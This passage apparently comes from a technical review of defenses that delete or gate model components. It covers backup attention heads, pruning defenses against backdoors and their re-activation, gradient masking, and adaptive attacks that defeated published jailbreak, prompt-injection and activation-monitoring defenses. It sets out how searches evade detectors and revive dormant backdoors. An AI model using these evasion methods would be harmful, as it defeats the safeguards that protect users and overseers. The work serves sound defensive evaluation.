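$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2$$

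Here *p* is the intact model's probability for a token and *v̄* is the average change, weighted by those probabilities. Changes to likely tokens count most, and adding the same amount to every logit doesn't count because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

If A is the primary set in the OR example, ablating B changes the output by 0 while A is intact and by 1 after A is removed, so B gets a positive score. Irrelevant components score zero because ablating them has no effect either time, and so do components that are equally important before and after A is removed.

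Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can fail to tell a dormant backup from an irrelevant part. They construct a model with the logits

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \left[q + (1 - q)\,b\right] w$$

where *w* is the change to the logits that produces the behavior. The value of *q* is 1 while the primary set runs and 0 once it is gone. The backup's activity *b* is 1 unless someone ablates it. A second component, *n*, is also active at 1 but does not appear in the formula at all.

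When *q* is 1, the formula multiplies *b* by zero. Ablating *b* changes nothing, its gradient is zero, and its activity is the same as *n*'s, so any score computed from these three measurements is the same for both components. When *q* drops to 0, *b* supplies all of *w*. Ablating *b* then removes the behavior, while ablating *n* still changes nothing.

The proof shows only that such a model can exist, and it assumes a completely dormant backup. It also covers only methods that score each component separately, so comparing components with one another may still find the backup.

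A further proof shows that the change in a component's effect, before 𝓔 turns it into a single number, equals the sum of all the interactions that link the component to the primary set. With three name movers there are seven of these interactions: three pairs, three triples and one group of four. The method measures only their total, in which interactions of opposite sign can cancel out.

The method takes little compute and needs no gradients. It runs the model twice for each candidate, once without that candidate and once without both the candidate and the primary set. It also needs one shared run without the primary set. For the 141 remaining heads of GPT-2 small, this comes to 283 forward passes over the test prompts, not counting the run of the intact model. Measuring only the pairs would take 567. Scoring all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B took six minutes on a single GPU.

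### How well it finds the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested the ranking against the eight documented backups, using 96 prompts. They report AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941. Single ablation in the intact model reached 0.603, and the best intact-model attribution score, a gradient method adapted from *AtP* (2024), reached 0.665. Measuring effects only after the removal reached only 0.758, because heads that were important all along also rank high.

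A defender would need a short list of heads, which was less accurate than the AUC suggests. Only four of the top eight heads and six of the top twenty were documented backups. The others may still take part in the repair. After removing the name movers, the researchers held the top eight heads at their normal output, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.90. It fell by a further 0.57 when they held the eight documented backups instead, and by 0.27 when they held random heads.

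Some of the documented backups may already be active before the name movers are removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined the four that behave most like name movers and found that three had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were running, while the effect of another documented backup grew from 0.05 to 0.31. A score based on growth would tend to miss heads whose effect stays the same, even though a defender would need to delete them too.

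Gong and colleagues also ran Wang and colleagues' completeness test, removing the name movers from both the circuit and the full model. When the circuit had no backups, the resulting drops in logit difference were 0.47 apart. Adding the top eight heads to the circuit narrowed the gap to 0.24, while adding random heads gave a gap of 0.50. Adding instead the eight heads with the largest effects after the removal narrowed it to 0.18, but only one of them was a documented backup. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a defender has found the right heads.

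The backups' place in the ranking depends on which heads are missing, not just on how serious the damage is. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in the damage they caused, the size of the change in the output, and their depth in the model. With each of these sets as the primary set, the average AUC was about 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

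This also means the method needs a good starting set of primary heads. The defender's list can be incomplete, since one correct name mover was enough for an AUC of 0.94, but wrong entries make the results worse. Adding one unrelated head to the three correct ones lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74.

### Results on eight other models

No other model has a documented set of backups, so Gong and colleagues used an indirect test on eight models with up to 8 billion parameters. The task was to continue a random sequence of tokens that had already appeared once. In each model, they removed the four heads most responsible for doing this, plus ten more that the method selected. They then compared the damage with the damage from removing the same four heads plus ten random ones.

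The selected heads did more damage in all eight models, from 1.9 times as much in Pythia-160M to 22 times in Qwen2.5-7B. The ratio averaged 6.7 across model families. But the gradient method that had done poorly at finding the known backups reached 6.9 using only the intact model. The test measures total damage, so a head that was already important counts as much as one that takes over. The results therefore show that the method that selected these heads finds important heads in other models, but not that it finds backups there better than simpler methods do.

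A more direct test compared the heads' ranking by score with their ranking by how much repair each one did, across four groups of primary heads and three prompt formats. The two rankings agreed better than chance in 11 of the 12 combinations, but the average correlation was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

### Clues in the intact model

Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of their output rose and fell with that of the name movers. This ranking needed no ablation and reached an AUC of 0.93, almost as high as their own method's. So on this task, many of the backups can be found in advance if the name movers are known.

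But the heads that this ranking selected were a poor substitute for the documented backups. The researchers deleted each list of heads together with the name movers and measured how far the logit difference was from its value after deleting the documented heads. The distance was 1.79 for heads that were active together, 0.99 for heads chosen by conditional co-ablation, and 1.24 for random heads. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) likewise uses joint activity to propose groups of heads, which ablation must then confirm. Groups found this way passed the ablation test in two models with about a billion parameters. In a third model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward parts, the group was statistically real, but ablating it improved the model's predictions.

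Another approach is to restore components instead of removing them, much as Garg and Beck did with damaged inputs. The researcher runs the model on an altered prompt that does not produce the behavior, then restores one component at a time. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that this reveals both inputs to an OR gate, since either one is enough to bring the output back. It misses the inputs to an AND gate, which single removals find.

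Vaidyanathan and colleagues saw both patterns in GPT-2 small. The four backups that behave like name movers ranked between 4th and 12th when the researchers restored heads, and between 15th and 128th when they removed them. Restoring heads worked badly for nine earlier heads that help detect the repeated name, because the altered prompts contained no repeated name. Only one of the nine ranked in the top 26 with this method, while all nine did when the researchers removed heads.

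Chen and colleagues therefore combine the two tests, which takes little extra computation. On three tasks in GPT-2 small, deleting the circuits found this way did more damage than deleting equally large circuits found by removal alone. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) also separate heads that can replace each other from heads that work only in combination. They argue that a single interaction score for each pair mixes up these two relationships.

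### Cutting, rescoring and repeating

A defender without a primary set can remove a few parts, score the remaining ones again, and repeat. Researchers who shrink models have long worked in steps. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) ranked heads by an estimate of their importance and removed them one by one, because testing every combination was impractical. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) recomputes the scores after each removal because the old scores no longer describe the changed model.

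*Dissecting Language Models* uses this procedure to delete a skill. It removes 2% of the feed-forward neurons, scores the remaining ones in the damaged model, and repeats, partly because backups may appear after each cut. This worked only slightly better than choosing all the neurons at once. Damage to other abilities also builds up. In the largest OPT model, reducing accuracy on code by about 80% also reduced accuracy on general text by about 20%.

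Rescoring also helped in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), which removed a quarter of a model's layers. Removing the layers in steps, with rescoring between them, preserved more accuracy overall than ranking the layers once, with small exceptions on two datasets. But the goal was to keep the model working, so a layer that others can replace was a good one to remove. The result is therefore weak support for a defender, who wants the behavior to stop.

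In the OR example, rescoring would find B once A was gone, because ablating B would then have a large effect. But if the defender ranks components by single ablations, A and B both score zero at first, so neither gets cut and rescoring fails. *Dissecting Language Models* partly avoids this by ranking neurons by how active they are on the unwanted task compared with other text. Two redundant neurons can then both rank high from the start, but a backup that is inactive until the first cut still can't be found this way before the cut.

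A defender could also check for missed components afterward. *AtP* does this by ablating random subsets of the low-scoring components, which gives a statistical limit on how large the missed effects are likely to be. But random subsets are a mild test, and they did not reveal the largest gaps in Wang and colleagues' circuit.

### What ordinary prompts leave out

Conditional co-ablation does not identify the primary set, which Gong and colleagues treat as a separate problem. They tested the method on names and repeated sequences. A defender would first have to find the components that make the model follow injected instructions or comply with harmful requests, and an error in that step would carry over into the search for backups.

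AUC stayed at 0.92 or higher on two other sentence patterns, but these were still ordinary sentences about two people and a gift. Heimersheim and Nanda caution that such results apply only to the kind of prompts tested.

To see why this matters for a defense, add a third component to the OR gate:

$$\text{output} = 1 - \operatorname{ReLU}(1 - A - B - C)$$

Suppose C is 0 on every prompt the defender tries and 1 on some unusual text. Ablating C then changes nothing in the defender's tests, whether or not A and B are running, so conditional co-ablation gives it a score of zero. The defender deletes A and B, and the output falls to 0 on every test prompt, but any text that sets C to 1 brings the unwanted answer back.

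## Why can a defense that stops known attacks fail against chosen inputs?

A removed behavior can return in other ways besides text that activates C in the three-part OR example, and a test that detects one kind of recovery can miss another.

### Three ways a behavior can return

Self-repair happens automatically on ordinary inputs, as with the backup name movers. A defender can therefore detect it with a static test, which runs a fixed set of known attacks on the altered model and counts how many still work.

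A surviving route is a set of remaining components that could produce the behavior but that ordinary inputs do not activate. It has no effect until someone finds text that activates it. A static test may miss it completely, because the people who wrote the known attacks did not need that route.

Relearning requires new training, which changes the model's weights until the surviving components do the job of the deleted ones. An attacker who can only send text cannot change the weights.

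Self-repair and surviving routes can involve the same components. Self-repair varies in strength from prompt to prompt, so a backup head might restore a little of the behavior on most prompts and nearly all of it on a few.

### From sample attacks to a search

Suppose a defender has 100 sample attacks that all work on the intact model. Ninety of them produce the unwanted behavior through route A, eight through route B and two through route C. The defender cuts route A, and the measured attack success rate falls from 100% to 10%.

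An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt is an independent draw from the same pool and succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With *p* = 0.1 and 20 attempts, this is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. If the defender also cuts route B, *p* falls to 0.02 and the chance to about 33%. The attacker would then need about 104 attempts to get back to 88%. Cutting B helps if each attempt costs money or risks a blocked account, but it doesn't stop a patient attacker.

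Attempts are rarely independent. Small variations on a failed prompt tend to fail together, so an attacker who blindly repeats them can succeed less often than the formula predicts, while one who learns from failures can succeed much more often.

Suppose one wording gives the defended model a one-in-a-million chance of beginning its reply with agreement, and a second wording raises this to one in 10,000. Both fail, so a static test counts both as zero, but a guided search keeps the second wording and changes it further. The number of attempts it needs depends on whether the scores lead step by step toward route C. The 2% figure is only the share of old attacks that happened to use C, written when the easier route A was still open, so it does not measure how easily a search can reach C.

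In general, a static test estimates an average, while an attacker looks for a maximum. Let *s(x)* be the probability that the defended model shows the behavior on input *x*, let *D* be the pool of sample attacks, and let *X* be every input the attacker could send. The two quantities are

$$\text{average} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[s(x)], \qquad \text{maximum} = \max_{x \in X} s(x)$$

The average success rate across attacks can be close to zero even if one input always works. A modest sample also leaves that average uncertain. If the true rate were 3%, 100 random attacks would all fail about 5% of the time, so a defender who sees no successes in 100 can't confidently rule out a rate that high. At that rate, an attacker who made 20 random attempts would succeed at least once 46% of the time.

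### Pruning against backdoors

Backdoors in image and speech recognition networks are an early example of this problem. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that someone trains into a network to respond to a chosen trigger. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) reproduced three backdoors. One made a face recognition network identify anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as the same chosen person.

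The triggers activated neurons that were nearly inactive on clean inputs, so a simple defense is to delete those neurons. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, ranks the neurons of the last convolutional layer by their average activity, and deletes them starting with the least active. Deleting neurons until accuracy had fallen by 4% reduced the success rate of the face backdoor from 99% to 0%. It reduced the success rate of the speech backdoor from 77% to 13%, and that of a backdoor that made the network misread traffic signs from 98% to 35%.

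Liu and colleagues then designed an attack for someone who expects this defense. The attacker trains a normal network, removes its quiet neurons, and trains the backdoor into the remaining neurons. The attacker then puts the removed neurons back, adjusted so that they stay silent. The defender deletes these silent neurons first, but the backdoor is in neurons that the network also needs for clean inputs.

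Against this pruning-aware attack, the face backdoor kept working until accuracy on clean inputs had dropped below 23%. Reducing the speech backdoor's success rate to 13% lowered accuracy by 55% with this attack, compared with 4% without it.

The researchers then proposed fine-pruning, which deletes the quiet neurons and briefly retrains the network on clean data. Retraining alone often leaves an ordinary backdoor in place because clean data barely activates its neurons, so training hardly changes them. Pruning removes those neurons, and if the attacker has moved the backdoor into busier ones, retraining changes them. On the speech network, fine-pruning lowered the success rate to 2% for the ordinary attack and 0% for the pruning-aware one, while retraining alone left it at 44% and 52%. After fine-pruning, the traffic-sign backdoor still succeeded 29% and 37% of the time, respectively.

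This attacker controls the training and so has far more power than one who only chooses text. Moving the backdoor onto the neurons that remain after deletion is a case of relearning. For text attacks, the result shows only that a rule for choosing which neurons to delete can appear sound against attacks designed without regard to it and still fail against one that takes it into account.

### Backdoors that lie dormant

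Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, considered a weaker attacker, who plants the backdoor but can alter only the trigger after the defender has treated the network. They tested six defenses, most of which retrain the network instead of deleting parts of it, against seven backdoors in an image classifier.

On average, the defenses cut the success rate of the original triggers from 98% to 17%. Zhu and colleagues then searched for a change to each trigger that moved no pixel by more than 5% of its range. The altered triggers succeeded 94% of the time when the search used the network's gradients, and 60% of the time when it used only the network's output scores and at most 10,000 queries per image.

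To check whether the old backdoors were still there, the researchers measured how neurons linked to the backdoor responded to triggered images. They compared the defended network D with the original backdoored network A and with a clean network C that never had a backdoor. If *S* is the similarity between two networks' responses in layer *l*, and there are *N* layers, their measure is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{l}_{D,A} - S^{l}_{C,A}}{S^{l}_{A,A} - S^{l}_{C,A}}$$

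A value of 1 means that the neurons respond as they did before the defense, and 0 that they respond as in a clean network. The value often stayed high even when the original trigger almost never worked. One defense, FST, resets the network's final layers, which cuts the backdoor's connection to the output but leaves much of the earlier activity in place. Against FST, the original triggers succeeded 2% of the time, while the altered ones succeeded 96% of the time.

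A control experiment weakens these results as evidence for surviving routes. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same search against clean networks of the same design, trained on the same images, it succeeded 85% of the time with gradients and 57% without. Most of the 94% could therefore have come from the general fragility of image classifiers. The gap was wider on a harder set of images, where the search succeeded on 71% of attempts against defended networks and 40% against clean ones. Leftover backdoors seem to help the attacker, but a successful search does not by itself show that the attack used the old route.

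### Can text reach a surviving route?

An attacker can adjust an image's pixels almost continuously, but must build a prompt out of whole tokens. This restriction may help the defender, because a surviving route is useful to the attacker only if some sequence of tokens can activate it. In the OR example, C might switch on only at an internal value that no text produces, in which case no prompt could exploit the route even though it remained in the weights.

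Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, studied a related question, which is whether some input exists for every possible output. They proved that the answer is almost always yes for transformers that normalize the residual stream before each layer reads it, as most current ones do. If *x* is the input to such a layer, LN is the normalization and *f* is whatever the layer computes, then the output is

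$$y = x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

An input *x* that produces a chosen *y* must satisfy *x* = *y* − *f*(LN(*x*)). Normalization limits the size of the input to *f*, which limits the size of its output, so the right-hand side always lies inside a fixed ball around *y*. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a continuous map from a ball into itself maps at least one point to itself, and that point is the required input. Repeating the argument layer by layer extends the result to the whole model.

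The proof works for any continuous *f*. Deleting heads or neurons changes *f* but leaves it continuous, so the theorem still applies to a model defended only by removal. Jiang and Haghtalab demonstrated the effect on GPT-2 by making its final layer produce a 37-word sentence from a newspaper article published years after the model was trained.

However, the proof lets the attacker set the input vectors freely. An attacker who writes text can use only the vectors of real tokens. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so there are about 10^94 possible strings of 20 tokens. These are far too many to test, but they are still isolated points in a continuous space, and the input the attacker needs may lie between them. Jiang and Haghtalab say their theorems do not directly apply to prompt attacks on models that write one token at a time.

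Even when such an input exists, the attacker still needs a way to find it. An attacker who aims at an exact output also has to know that output in advance, so the theorem is a poor guide to extracting knowledge the attacker lacks. Attacks such as GCG partly avoid this limit by targeting only a known opening and letting the model generate the rest.

### Evidence from optimized prompts

Experiments with real prompts give a more direct answer. Some defenses leave the model alone and watch its internal activity for signs of a jailbreak. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tested four such detectors against attacks built to evade them. They extended GCG's score with a penalty for being noticed:

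$$\mathcal{L} = (1 - \lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{jailbreak}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{evasion}}$$

The weight λ sets how strongly the search favors prompts that evade detection. One detector, HiddenDetect, compares the model's activity in selected layers with a direction associated with refusal, so the search penalized prompts for high similarity to that direction. The resulting prompts jailbroke Llama-2-7B 81% of the time and Vicuna-7B 90% of the time, and HiddenDetect caught almost none of them.

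A search can find token sequences that produce harmful replies while keeping a chosen internal signal weak. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attack moved the behavior into parts of the network that the detector did not monitor. They did not identify those parts, and weakening a signal is different from succeeding after the components that carry it are removed. Their detector, which tracks a prompt's path through all the layers, still caught 85% of the attacks adapted to it, so evading one detector does not mean evading every design.

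In *H-Node Attack and Defense in Large Language Models*, Yocam, Vaidyan and Wang (2026) measured how many of an attacker's targets a defense left unguarded. The defender and the attacker used different training data to pick the 50 internal dimensions that best separated made-up answers from grounded ones. In OPT-125M, only 18 dimensions appeared on both lists, so the defender was not suppressing the attacker's other 32. When the defense picked its targets again after each pass, it found some of the dimensions it had missed. But the attacker wrote values directly into the running model, so the experiment doesn't show that a prompt could produce those values.

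Removing a component also reveals little about what a chosen input can make that component do. In an example from *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026), a model still refuses a harmful request when an attention head linked to refusal is zeroed, but complies when five optimized tokens draw that head's attention away.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether attacks on a model with deleted components succeed by using known backups. To test this, researchers could remove a documented set of heads, search for inputs that restore the behavior, and then ablate the known backups while the model processes those inputs. If this stopped the attacks, but ablating equally important heads elsewhere did not, the attacks would probably rely on the backups. The clean networks in Zhu, Liang and Wu's work show why the comparison is necessary. Without it, researchers could not tell whether the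 search had found inputs that use the backups or some unrelated weakness.

### Random pruning and gradient masking

An attacker's search can also fail even though a working input exists. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) proposed a defense that later became a standard example of this. It silences a different random set of neurons every time an image classifier runs, on the theory that an attacker cannot tailor an image to a network whose active parts keep changing.

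In each layer, the method draws neurons at random with replacement and silences those it never draws. With *r* draws, neuron *j*, whose activation is *h*, has this chance of surviving:

$$1 - (1 - p_j)^r, \qquad p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}$$

Suppose three neurons have activations of 6, 3 and 1, and the method makes two draws. Their chances of being kept are 84%, 51% and 19%. The method divides each kept neuron's activation by its chance of being kept, which leaves the average unchanged. Strong neurons therefore usually stay, and the network keeps most of its accuracy.

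Dhillon and colleagues reported that their defended network was more accurate under attack than the unprotected one. Most of their attacks changed the image in a single step, although they also tried one that took many steps.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked the random pruning defense again the same year. A gradient computed on one run reflects only the neurons that survived that run, so they averaged the gradients from ten runs at every step of a long search. They also fixed a numerical fault that made some gradients explode. Accuracy on altered images fell to 0%, with no pixel changed by more than about 3% of its range. Random pruning had made the search noisier, but images that fooled the network still existed.

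This is an example of gradient masking, in which a defense hides useful gradients from the attacker but does not remove the inputs that defeat it. Athalye and colleagues describe several causes. A step that cannot be differentiated, such as rounding, gives no gradient or a wrong one. Randomness makes each gradient unreliable, and a very long chain of calculations can shrink gradients to nothing or make them extremely large. They examined nine defenses accepted at one leading conference, found that seven depended on gradient masking, and broke six completely and one partly.

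Permanently deleting a head does not in itself mask gradients, since the rest of the network can still be differentiated. But a dormant route can have a similar effect. Suppose that C in the OR example is

$$C = \operatorname{ReLU}(u - 5)$$

where *u* measures some feature of the text. As long as *u* is below 5, C stays at zero and small changes to *u* make no difference. A gradient search that starts at *u* = 2 gets no hint that the route exists. A person or a language model that rewrites the whole prompt might jump straight to *u* = 6. This is some protection against gradient searches, but a defender who tests with nothing else will overestimate it.

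Athalye and colleagues list warning signs of masked gradients. A defense is suspect if single-step attacks beat longer searches, if attacks without gradients beat attacks with them, or if random guessing finds inputs that a gradient search missed. It is also suspect if attacks don't succeed more often when the attacker may change the input more, or if they don't reach 100% success when there is no limit on the change. The last sign suits images better than prompts, because "no limit" is less clearly defined for text that must still carry a particular request. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers had come to treat passing these checks as enough to show that a defense is sound, although the list does not cover every case.

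### "The Attacker Moves Second"

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues applied the same reasoning to language models. They attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using methods tailored to each. Earlier evaluations of most of these defenses had found attack success rates near zero, but the tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

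None of the 12 defenses deletes, silences or gates heads or neurons. Three add or rearrange instructions in the prompt, three retrain the model on examples of attacks, four use a separate model to filter inputs or outputs, and two use a check kept secret from the attacker. The study is therefore evidence about how researchers test defenses, but not direct evidence about whether removing components works.

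Nasr and colleagues searched for attacks in four ways. The first used gradients, as GCG does. The second used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks, with five rounds of feedback in each session. The third was an evolutionary search that kept a pool of promising attacks and used a language model to improve them, with up to 800 queries per target. The fourth was a competition in which more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand for $20,000 in prizes.

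Spotlighting is a prompt defense that uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which planted text is meant to make an AI assistant do something else. They used a fixed template that comes with AgentDojo for the static attack, and the evolutionary search for the other.

| Model | Static attack, no defense | Search, no defense | Static attack, Spotlighting | Search, Spotlighting |
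|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 28% | 99% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 100% | 28% | 99% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 1% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 0% | 47% |

The rise from 1% to 99% is on Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama that its developers had already trained to resist injections. The static test's attack success rate on that model was only 5% without Spotlighting, so the defense contributed little to the 1% result. On GPT-5 Mini, the static rate was 0% with or without Spotlighting, so that test could not have shown whether the defense did anything. The search succeeded at a rate of 75% without the defense and 47% with it. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search budget would close much of this gap, but they did not test that.

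The median number of queries needed for a first successful attack on Gemini was 13 without Spotlighting and 14 with it. On Meta SecAlign, it was 37 in both cases. Spotlighting therefore had almost no effect on whether attacks on these models succeeded or how many queries they took.

Knowing how the defense works also helped the attack. MELON, one of the defenses with a secret check, runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON. Given MELON's design, it succeeded 95% of the time, because it found instructions that applied only in the run with the user's request.

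People were the most reliable attackers. People and the evolutionary search attempted the same 29 situations. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors the people, because many of them worked on each situation and the search had only one run. Among the people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) later found a similar weakness with attackers who had far fewer attempts. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, they planted deceptive pop-ups on web pages that an AI agent visits. The attacker knew how each defense worked but had no access to its weights, and could revise a pop-up at most ten times. The attacks achieved their full aim about 92% of the time on average, across 21 combinations of agents and defenses.

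### What a sound test has to report

Deleting heads changes which inputs succeed as attacks, so attacks collected on the intact model show only which of those attacks the deletion stops. A tester therefore has to run the search for attacks again on the defended model, with the deletion or gate in place while the search computes its scores. If the defender changes which heads to delete, the tester has to repeat the search.

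The report also needs to state the search budget, because a search can look hopeless shortly before it succeeds. When Nasr and colleagues attacked Data Sentinel, another defense with a secret check, the early attempts all scored badly, and a tester who stopped there would have called the defense robust. Partway through the search, the attacking model found a few texts that partly worked, and it then improved rapidly.

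Athalye and colleagues consider it meaningless to cap the attacker's computing power, since making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defense safer. Nasr and colleagues agree, though they allow that a defense could be sound if breaking it took more computation than anyone could perform, as with good encryption. Every experiment still has to stop somewhere, so a fair approach is to report the attack's success rate at many levels of effort, from a few queries up to the limit. If two defenses both fail on half of all targets after 800 queries, but one reached that level after 20 queries and the other after 700, the second is better. These results also show whether the success rate was still rising when the test ended.

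A curve is also better than a median. The medians from Nasr and colleagues exclude every target that the search never broke, so a defense that stops attacks on the hard targets but not the easy ones can appear to make attacks faster.

Testing a defense requires several kinds of search for attacks because each can fail for its own reasons. Athalye and colleagues recommend counting the best attack on each input instead of averaging success rates across methods. If a gradient search breaks five of ten targets and attacks written by a language model break the other five, each method has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker using both breaks all ten.

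Someone also has to read the model's replies, because an attack can score well without defeating the defense. Against a defense called StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which worked because language models tend to echo repeated text. The higher score was not evidence about the defense, so Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand.

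Running the same search on the intact model would show how much protection a component-removal defense adds, as that comparison did for Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini. Running it on a model with the same number of heads removed at random would show whether the choice of heads matters or whether any similar damage would have disrupted the attack. The defended model and the randomly damaged one also need tests of general ability, because a model that has lost most of its ability to answer is hard to jailbreak.

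If every search fails, the tester has shown that these methods did not break the defense within this budget. This is much stronger evidence for the defense than a low success rate for old attacks, though it doesn't prove that no working input exists.

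## Does pruning or gating attention stop injected instructions?

A model takes in planted instructions through its attention heads, so two defenses from 2026 interfere with how it attends to untrusted text. CachePrune deletes part of what the model stores about that text. Heads of Security, the gating defense by Shilov and colleagues, limits how strongly each head can attend to it. Both papers report searches for new attacks with the defense in place, but the amount of effort differed greatly.

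### Heads that turn toward the injected text

Some heads attend less to the original instruction when a prompt contains an injection. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Attention Tracker* by adding up each head's attention from the last token of the prompt to the original instruction. In Llama-3-8B, certain heads attended strongly to the instruction on harmless prompts but shifted toward the injected text on prompts with an injection, which the researchers call the distraction effect. Types of attack that succeeded more often also drew more attention away from the instruction.

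To find these heads, Hung and colleagues had a language model write 30 random sentences and made an attacked copy of each by adding a simple injection. A head qualifies if

$$(\mu_N - k\sigma_N) - (\mu_A + k\sigma_A) > 0$$

where *μ* is the head's average attention to the instruction and *σ* its standard deviation, on the harmless prompts *N* and the attacked prompts *A*. The researchers set *k* to 4, so the two groups have to be far apart. Suppose a head gives the instruction 60% of its attention on harmless prompts, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and 15% on attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 4. The result is (60 − 20) − (15 + 16) = 9, and the head qualifies. In Llama-3-8B about 0.3% of the heads did, or roughly three out of 1,024.

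The detector averages these heads' attention to the instruction and rejects the input if the average is too low. On a public set of short injections, it reached an AUC of 0.99 with the selected heads and 0.82 with all heads. The results show that the heads' attention shifts during an attack, but the detector removes nothing from the model, so it is still unclear whether removing the heads would stop the attack.

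The selected heads may also be the wrong ones for AI agents, which read long outputs from tools such as email and banking software. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) tested the detector on AgentDojo's banking and office-chat tasks. Its AUC averaged 0.57 across five models, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.97 on the short injections.

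In Qwen2-1.5B, Kawasaki and Lee found that about 42% of heads attended more to the user's request when an AgentDojo task contained an attack. The selection rule discards all such heads. A classifier that could use shifts in both directions reached an average AUC of 0.94, but only after training on AgentDojo examples. The weights it learned from them had almost nothing in common with those it learned from other kinds of injection. These results are rough because there were only 51 AgentDojo samples, but they suggest that heads chosen for pruning by observing a few simple attacks may be the wrong ones for other attacks.

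### How CachePrune chooses what to remove

*CachePrune* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) prunes "neurons" in the key-value cache, where a neuron is one entry of a layer's key or value vectors. Zeroing a neuron removes that entry for every token in the untrusted document but doesn't change the cached entries for the user's own request.

To choose the neurons, the researchers first need a number for how far the model leans toward the injection. They take a prompt that contains one and find two likely replies, one that obeys the injection and one that answers the user. They then compare the probabilities of the first token of each:

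$$\mathcal{L} = p\,(y^{\text{injected}}_1 \mid x) - p\,(y^{\text{user}}_1 \mid x)$$

The first token is informative because the models usually settled on one task or the other within a token or two. Using the whole reply worked less well. On one test with Llama-3-8B, attacks succeeded 15% of the time when the whole reply was used, compared with 7% for the first token alone.

Each neuron *i* then gets an attribution score at each token *t* of the document, which is its activation *h* times the gradient:

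$$a_{i,t} = h_{i,t}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_{i,t}}$$

A neuron's score at each token estimates how much the lean toward the injection would fall if the neuron's activation were zero. For example, if the activation is 2 and the lean grows by 0.03 for each unit of activation, the score is 0.06. The neuron's final score is its highest at any token, so a neuron that matters at only one token can still score high.

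Some high-scoring neurons also carry facts that the model needs to answer the user. To protect these, Wang and colleagues score every neuron separately for the injected reply and the user's reply, then convert each score into a share of that reply's total. They prune a neuron only if its share for the injected reply is larger by more than twice the smaller share, which means more than three times as large when both shares are positive. A neuron with 0.04% of the injected total and 0.01% of the user's total can be pruned, but one with 0.02% and 0.01% cannot.

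This protection matters more when the defender prunes more. The researchers measured answer quality by F1, which scores word overlap with a reference answer from 0 to 100. On harmless prompts, Llama-3-8B scored 28 with no pruning. With 5% of its neurons pruned, it scored 27 with the protection and 6 without it.

The default mask zeroes only 0.5% of the neurons. Wang and colleagues learned it from eight sample prompts and then applied it unchanged to all test prompts. Two of the tests ask questions about a passage (SQuAD and HotpotQA), and the third asks for a summary of a conversation (WildChat). The attack success rates without and with the mask were:

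| Model | SQuAD | HotpotQA | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 27.9% → 7.4% | 69.0% → 15.2% | 14.5% → 2.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 9.0% → 0.7% | 25.6% → 5.5% | 2.0% → 0.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10.2% → 0.7% | 21.7% → 1.8% | 3.3% → 1.9% |

On the two question-answering tests, F1 on harmless prompts stayed the same or rose slightly. Halving the chosen activations gave weaker protection than zeroing them. With halving, 10.8% of attacks on Llama-3-8B succeeded on SQuAD.

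The mask removed more key entries than value entries, mostly in the middle layers. Wang and colleagues therefore think that pruning mainly changes how later tokens attend to the document and leaves most of its content available in the values.

Masks also worked on attacks unlike the ones they were learned from. The researchers learned a mask from each of four styles of injection and tested it on all four. Attacks succeeded 28% to 37% of the time without a mask and 7% to 15% with one, whichever style the mask was learned from. Changing the planted task mattered more than changing the style. A mask learned from programming tasks cut the success rate of other text tasks from 45% to 17%, while a mask learned from those text tasks cut it to 9%.

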